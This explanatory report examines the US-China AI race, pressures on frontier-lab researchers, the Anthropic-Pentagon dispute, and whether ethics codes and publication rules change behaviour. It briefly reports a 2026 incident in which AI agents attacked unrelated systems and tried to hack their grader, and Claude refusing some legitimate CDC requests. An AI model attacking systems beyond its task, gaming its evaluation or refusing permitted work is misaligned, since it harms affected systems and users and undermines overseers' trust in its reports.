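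Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads do not last, citing the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are no longer current, and a 2% difference in scores does not measure how many months separate two developers. But the figures show that a lead can shrink quickly even when the leader has much more computing power.

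Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and to their use of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's commerce ministry says the accusation of large-scale distillation is baseless. If Anthropic is right, the same methods could shrink future leads unless the United States can stop them.

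An old forecast from Anthropic provides a rough test. In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Competitors were still close behind at the end of 2026. The forecast was about later models, so it could still come true, but there is little sign of that so far.

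Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think the future could be different. Suppose a Chinese company follows the same path as an American one, six months later. If AI progresses by one unit every six months, the American company is one unit ahead. If progress speeds up to four units every six months, its lead grows to four units, but the Chinese company still reaches each level six months later. The lead brings lasting power only if the leader can use those six months to prevent the other side from catching up.

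Some people who expect the leader to dominate think it could force rival AI programmes to stop, through threats or an attack. Aschenbrenner hoped instead for a deal in which weaker countries would accept limits on their AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. Believing that a lead would last therefore means predicting what the American government would be willing to do to a nuclear power, and assuming that the technology could overcome China's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, because he thinks countermeasures could protect such weapons even from superintelligence.

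The word "lead" can also refer to several different advantages. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks what it should lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other puts AI into more factories and builds more drones. A better model threatens another country only if somebody turns it into a working weapon or cyberattack that the other side cannot counter.

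### Would it matter who won?

China's authoritarian government runs extensive surveillance, and powerful AI could make it much harder for citizens to resist. Aschenbrenner feared that authoritarian governments would use superintelligence for total control at home and conquest abroad. The danger to Chinese citizens is easier to establish than the danger to other countries, because a government that represses its own people does not necessarily try to conquer others. But a decisive advantage would remove much of what restrains a government, so its past behaviour is only partly reassuring.

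Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone establish a dictatorship within the United States. They also doubt that an American government would necessarily use its lead to make AI safer, because the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, rejected the whole argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026). He compared the claim that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China with each American company's claim that it alone can be trusted to deploy the technology morally, which cannot be true of them all. His main objection is that "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely". The winner's political values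 matter little if it loses control of its system.

Amodei's own evidence supports part of this objection. His essay relies on the idea that American companies are preventing dangers that Chinese projects would neglect, but it also describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Even if American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, they may not be careful enough to prevent these dangers.

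Bengio's objection is weaker if AI turns out to be controllable, because the United States could then hold back for fear of an accident and face a China that had kept building without one. Bengio does not propose to give up building AI. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to develop AI that will not deceive people or resist their instructions, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. If LawZero succeeds, the case for racing with current methods will be weaker, but nobody can yet promise that it will succeed.

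### What would restraint change?

Restraint can mean anything from extra safety tests to a complete stop. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of most safety campaigners would set the United States back only about 1% or 2% in the race with China. A setback that small could hardly cancel a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate does not cover a pause, but most supporters of a pause want one only if China joins.

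Abiri calls trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The ban did not become law. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are competing, but argues that deregulation would not make a country safer. He says it gives up lasting protection for an advantage that may disappear within months, and makes it easier for hostile groups to get the same dangerous tools, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

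Abiri also argued that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he drew on concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. It also cannot settle the question of pacing, because pacing rules are meant to slow development.

A hypothetical example shows how much pacing Amodei's limit would allow. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of China and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of that speed while China continues as before, China catches up in 32 months. By then the Americans will have delayed their own progress by eight months, the size of their original lead. With a four-month lead, they could delay it by only four months.

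If the lead is less than a year, this rule cannot produce the extra year or two that Amodei wants. To get that time, the United States would have to enlarge its lead, persuade China to slow down, or find that its own slowdown also slows China. This helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown at home with strict export controls. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Anthropic considers access to advanced chips the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap.

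A slowdown at home might slow China too. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they will have less to copy when American companies release new models more slowly. Complaining about copying therefore makes it harder for American companies to claim that their own pace has no effect on China's. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that pacing American companies would probably also slow open models from other countries, though it calls this speculation. In the invented example, if the American slowdown reduces China's speed by an eighth, China needs 64 months to catch up, and the Americans can delay by 16 months before losing their lead.

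### How talk of a race can start one

In the worked game at C = 40, a developer is careful if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful. If its estimate is 60%, care has an expected payoff of 1 and speed 0.6, so it chooses care. If speeches about an all-out race lower its estimate to 40%, care is worth −1 and speed −0.6, so it speeds up. Its rival sees this and has a better reason to speed up too, even though neither has become greedier or less worried about disaster.

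The exchange after Amodei's September essay had some of these features. Amodei called for pacing and acknowledged that it would eventually require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to restrict China's access to chips to widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, although a private citizen wrote it. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of "fearmongering" that would disrupt international cooperation. The day after the essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published one accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Trump rejected a slowdown because it might help China.

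These statements show that distrust was already strong, but they do not prove that Amodei's essay made any Chinese laboratory work faster. Export controls and the visible progress of American models may have much more influence than speeches. Rendall and colleagues argue more cautiously that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed.

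Widening the lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would start a war over AI, since both countries have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Roussel and colleagues' model also suggests that a lead can be dangerous, because the country that is behind has more reason to race.

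### Facts and values

Whether China is racing, how long leads last and how much a slowdown would reduce the danger are questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them with confidence yet. How bad a Chinese victory would be depends partly on what the Chinese government would do, which is also a question of fact, and partly on values, so people who agreed about all the facts could still disagree about whether to race.

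Suppose that two Americans accept these invented probabilities:

| Outcome | If America races | If America holds back |
|---|---|---|
| America wins and keeps control | 70% | 45% |
| China wins and keeps control | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone loses control | 15% | 5% |

Both Americans value an American victory at 1 and a loss of control at 0. The first thinks a Chinese victory would be regrettable but tolerable, and values it at 0.8. For her, racing is worth 0.82 and holding back 0.85, so she prefers to hold back. The second values a Chinese victory at 0.5. For him, racing is worth 0.775 and holding back 0.70, so he prefers to race.

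The second American might come to favor holding back even if his view of China stayed the same. If he decided that losing control could mean human extinction and valued it at −2 instead of 0, racing would be worth 0.475 and holding back 0.60. A third person who accepted these values but thought holding back would not make losing control any less likely would still want to race.

Amodei and Bengio both want AI to advance more slowly, and much of their disagreement is factual. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Bengio thinks no company is ready to try.

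## How do companies and governments press researchers to race?

When researchers try to decide whether Amodei or Bengio is right, their employers usually have a stake in the answer, and their governments often do too.

### Pay, shares and stock market listings

Frontier companies pay researchers partly in shares, usually earned over several years, which gives researchers a financial reason to stay and to avoid pushing for a slowdown. Suppose a company promises a researcher shares worth $4 million over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million. If she stays and persuades the company to slow down, and the share price falls by a fifth as a result, she loses $800,000.

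Competition for staff has made some pay offers very large. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. High pay can also free people to act on their values, since someone who has already earned several million dollars can afford to resign.

According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that month when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Martin thought this gave even executives who sincerely wanted to slow down a strong incentive not to. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, so companies can resist this pressure to some extent, though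 a company can postpone a share sale without slowing the development of its models.

### Contracts, computing power and hiring

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and researchers who hear no criticism cannot tell how many colleagues share their doubts.

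Employers also control computing power. Experiments on the most capable models need more of it than universities can afford, so the managers who allocate it largely decide which questions researchers can study. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Other safety researchers have a reason to stay at these companies because they depend on them for computing power. Bengio acknowledged that people inside frontier companies have far more information and resources than outsiders do.

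Companies can also make it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that the company later dropped. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports her saying that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard about a new military contract because management never clearly announced it. Both were critics of Google's military work, and Google did not respond to the reporter before publication.

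The effect of hiring is harder to document, because people who object to a company's strategy may never apply. Anthropic's strategy is a race to the top, so a researcher who thinks nobody should build frontier models has little reason to join. Its staff may agree with the strategy without having been pressured. But a company can change its strategy after people join. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then removed the promise from its public principles in February 2025. Employees who had joined because of that promise had to accept the new policy, fight it or leave.

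### Motivated reasoning and fatalism

Bengio wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue. This is motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes shape what they accept as true. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the belief too hard to maintain. Bengio was a university professor, and his love of the work was enough to mislead him without a frontier company's shares or contracts. Curiosity similarly kept many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

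Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said in a *Time* interview that Bengio quoted that colleagues "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and concentrate on making their own work safe, even if they think everything may spiral out of control. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that many former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Martin saw a "collective fatalism" across the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it.

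In the worked game, motivated reasoning lowers a developer's estimate of the danger. Fatalism leaves that estimate high but lowers the developer's confidence that a rival will be careful. Either can turn a careful developer into a fast one. Evidence of danger might persuade a developer who has been playing it down, but a fatalist already believes in the danger and needs evidence that others would stop too.

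Coxon and Benton had both left, and people who stayed might explain themselves differently. Someone who has given up a well-paid job has a motive to believe that the sacrifice was necessary. Fatalism is also sometimes correct, because rivals may keep going whatever one person does. How much safety a worried researcher adds by staying depends largely on who would replace her. She adds little if the company could easily hire someone just as careful, but she may add a lot if such people are scarce.

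### Contracts for "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent military leaders an AI strategy with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, quoted an executive order that made it national policy to preserve American dominance in AI. In the strategy's section on responsible AI, the department promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

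Such language can make a researcher who wants more testing look disloyal. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signed could not forbid a use that the law allowed. Anthropic had been resisting that demand for months.

### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a military contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all remaining restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out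 this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each of the two bans. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help improve its reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented this kind of surveillance.

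Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

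At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and forbade all military contractors to do business with it. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Amodei, the government had never applied that label to an American company.

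The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast companies should build it. Still, other companies could see how they might be penalized for setting limits. The worked game shows how such a penalty could affect a race. At C = 40, a developer whose rival is careful gets 5 by being careful and 3 by going fast. If the government fines every careful developer 3, being careful brings only 2, and going fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, while a fine on fast developers can do the reverse.

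### How staff at other companies responded

In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon the two uses that Anthropic had refused, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others ..." they added (Reece, 2026). Players in a stag hunt also don't know what the others will do, and the signatories hoped to solve this problem by making their views public.

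About 225 people had signed at an early count in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. By March 10 there were nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). More than 100 Google employees who work on AI also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They used national rivalry to defend a company that had set limits, arguing that punishing a leading American AI company would hurt the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness.

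But the signatories did not control their companies' decisions. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted "any lawful purpose" terms.

In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google signed a contract for it anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them,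 Charlie Bullock, said that if the government asks, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He said OpenAI's contract seemed to offer somewhat more protection against surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

Each company that signed made it harder for the next to refuse. By the time Google agreed, it could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that Anthropic had suffered heavily for refusing.

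### Where the legal dispute stands

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had deployed them. The government then argued mainly that it didn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". Government agencies had also begun working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

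The ruling struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other was before a different court. Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not interfere remotely does not fully answer this worry, because a model can refuse a task without anyone intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused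 some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. However, the military tests each model before using it and can choose another supplier if it finds too many refusals.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves other contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk.

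### Duty to country and company

Researchers may do military work out of conviction rather than pressure. Many believe that they owe something to the country that protects them, and that soldiers should not have to fight with worse tools because engineers had scruples. They can also argue that elected leaders should decide how weapons are used, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but do not elect the staff of an AI company. Hegseth used this argument when he said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces.

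Amodei shares much of this view. He wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that military decisions belong to the government. By his account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Giving up that much revenue makes his commitment hard to dismiss as an excuse for making money, although cutting off those companies also helped Anthropic's standing in Washington.

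Loyalty to a company can be sincere for similar reasons. A researcher who thinks her employer is more careful than its rivals may work long hours to keep it ahead because she expects the public to be safer if it wins. She could be wrong, and she has a financial interest in believing this because she owns shares in the company, but she can still believe it sincerely.

The democratic argument is strongest where a legislature has considered a use of AI and allowed it, and weaker for surveillance that is legal only because lawmakers have not yet addressed it. It also does not justify everything the government did to Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The principle that elected officials control the military justifies ending a contract, but it does not require them to stop other contractors from doing unrelated business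 with the company.

### Pressure on researchers in China

Chinese researchers face some of the same pressures. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A law from the same year requires organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work. The AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they too have public investors to satisfy. American export controls make computing power scarcer in China, which gives whoever allocates it there more influence over what researchers can do.

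Outsiders know much less about how researchers in China experience these pressures. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused a military demand as Anthropic did, and there is no comparable court record or series of public resignations. Researchers may be silent because they agree with their employers or because dissent is dangerous. In 2020 the authorities halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. The regulators were also worried about financial risk, so the case shows that the Chinese state can hold a company back. Chinese technology workers do sometimes protest together, and in 2019 many joined an online campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, but they were not objecting to what they were building.

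Patriotism can be as sincere in China as in the United States. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that China should contribute to new technology instead of only building on other countries' inventions. DeepSeek has released its main models for anyone to download, so in this case national pride and Merton's norm of sharing findings seem to have supported each other.

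## Do codes, pledges and publication rules change what researchers do?

People have often ignored written rules, reworded their papers to satisfy them or, in Google's case, deleted them. This makes the rules less useful than they should be to a researcher whose employer wants her to cut corners, because she should be able to point to the text instead of arguing from her own opinion.

### The ACM code experiment

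The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it serves that purpose. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine just joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

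Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most of them from an online forum for programmers, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). Among the students, 5 of the 29 who had seen it said they would, compared with 7 of the 34 who had not. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals.

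The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, groups of 49 and 56 people can reliably show only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder about ethics. Participants also only predicted how they would behave at an imaginary company, where nobody could praise or discipline them.

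Some later writers have therefore overstated the result. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, cite it as a finding that such codes have virtually no effect on technology professionals, but failing to find an effect does not establish that there is almost none. McNamara and colleagues themselves listed six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect. No direct replication with software developers seems to have appeared since 2018. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research suggesting that codes have little influence partly because they often lack guidance concrete enough to act on.

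News of the Volkswagen scandal may have had more influence than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the case, and none of them would have built the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways. But the 19 students also knew that Volkswagen had been caught and had paid billions of dollars, which they could not have learned from a code of ethics.

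### What NeurIPS asked for

A conference has more influence over researchers than a professional society does, because it can reject their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a "broader impact statement" in every paper, covering the work's ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the instructions conflicted. On one page, NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. Researchers who foresaw no consequences from their theoretical work could write that in the statement.

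*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted that year. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. By a crude count of words, authors wrote more about benefits than harms. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most said they had spent less than two hours on their statement.

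Common subjects in these statements included bias, robustness and privacy, which an author can sensibly discuss for a single paper. Racing is harder to cover because no single paper causes it. A researcher could describe every likely misuse of her method and still help her employer speed up.

The requirement came with a new ethics review, which changed a few papers. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), 13 of more than 9,400 submissions went through it in 2020. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset.

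In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors had to state whether they had discussed possible harms to society, but could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. Any discussion counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page.

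*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of social impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers. The researchers searched for key phrases, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 90% that had made some attempt in 2020. Still, such a large drop suggests that most authors had written their statements because they had to. Of the 231 discussions the researchers read closely, 11% proposed a way to reduce harm and 2% put one into practice.

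A question about pay on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist did change what researchers disclosed. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, studied NeurIPS papers whose authors had hired online workers to label or produce data. With this question on the checklist, the share of these papers that disclosed pay rose from 4 of 34 to 26 of 48. The checklist also asked about approval by an ethics board, but the share mentioning it rose only from 18% to 19%. This is probably because authors can look up a wage while filling in the form but must seek ethics approval before the study begins.

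Routine answers are still common enough to draw criticism. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists encourage researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the checklist question on whether it discusses both good and bad effects, and explains that it mentions only good ones. ICML, another leading conference, offers authors a stock sentence about consequences that includes the words "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". A version of *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper about AI agents that create their own tools, still contains the template's instructions for using that sentence.

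### Do ethics objections change the research?

Researchers can change a paper more easily than the work behind it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) identified 446 papers that reviewers for the ICLR conference had flagged for ethical concerns, that were rejected or withdrawn, and that later reappeared in public. They compared the submitted version of each paper with the later one.

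| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

The substantial changes included removing information that identified people, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

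Many of the 83% of papers without substantial changes may have needed none, because reviewers can be wrong. The study also misses projects that researchers abandoned after a flag. But some of the 17% might have changed anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. The pattern of broken concessions is more informative than either percentage, because it suggests that many authors were responding to the reviewers' power over their papers.

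Nishi and colleagues recommended that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, so that an objection is not lost when a paper is rejected and submitted elsewhere. They also recommended reviewing projects before researchers have collected their data and run most of their experiments.

### GPT-2 and the case for withholding results

OpenAI tried a different kind of restraint in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs from a short prompt. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply.

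OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI did not consider the detector reliable enough to use alone.

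Others copied the work before the last stage. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others he changed his mind, partly because he did not want to undermine a new norm of caution. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy that they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. Their release was enough to defeat the plan, as one refusal had been enough to defeat fission secrecy in 1939.

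The best argument for withholding a model is that release is irreversible, while a developer who waits can always publish later. Delay also gives others time to prepare defences. OpenAI also argued that the field should practise making such decisions before the stakes were higher, so withholding GPT-2 could be useful even if the model was not very dangerous.

Critics suspected a publicity stunt and replied that outsiders could not check OpenAI's alarming claims without the model, which violated Merton's norm of organised scepticism. Withholding the model also hindered academics who wanted to study its biases or build detectors, while a well-funded propagandist could afford to make a copy. If companies decide what is too dangerous to share, they gain power over everyone else's research.

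Much of this disagreement is about whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. In computer security it often does, because a company that learns of a flaw can fix it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this reasoning applies poorly to AI, since many harmful uses exploit people and institutions, whose weaknesses are slow to fix. Withholding a model also has more effect when the model is expensive to rebuild. If rebuilding it costs $50,000, withholding delays others by a few months, but if it costs hundreds of millions, withholding keeps the model from nearly everyone except rival companies and governments.

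Commercial interests soon favoured secrecy as well. OpenAI described its methods for GPT-3 in 2020 but sold access to the model instead of releasing it. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

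Frontier companies now routinely keep such details secret, so withholding them is no longer strong evidence of a company's values. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a method because it is dangerous or because it is profitable. In 2019 OpenAI had to defend its decision to colleagues who expected it to publish, whereas a company that published its best methods today would have to explain to investors why it was helping competitors. Developers of open-weight models, including many in China, are the main exception.

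### Google's promise on weapons

In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* reported that the list included technologies likely to cause overall harm and weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. The list also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. The promise set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

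The promise still allowed other military work, and Pichai said Google would continue to help the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. But it seems to have contributed to Google's decision in October 2018 to withdraw from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

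Google's competitors moved closer to the military in the following years. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies. Google's list was still online on January 30, 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but Google had removed it by February 4. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the new principles instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence.

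Love, Solon and Alba (2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*) asked Google to explain the change, and the company referred them to a blog post which argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post appeals to national competition but does not explain why democracies could lead only if Google was free to build weapons. Google had kept the restriction for more than six years and was still one of the world's leading AI developers. Commercial competition for defence contracts is at least as plausible a motive.

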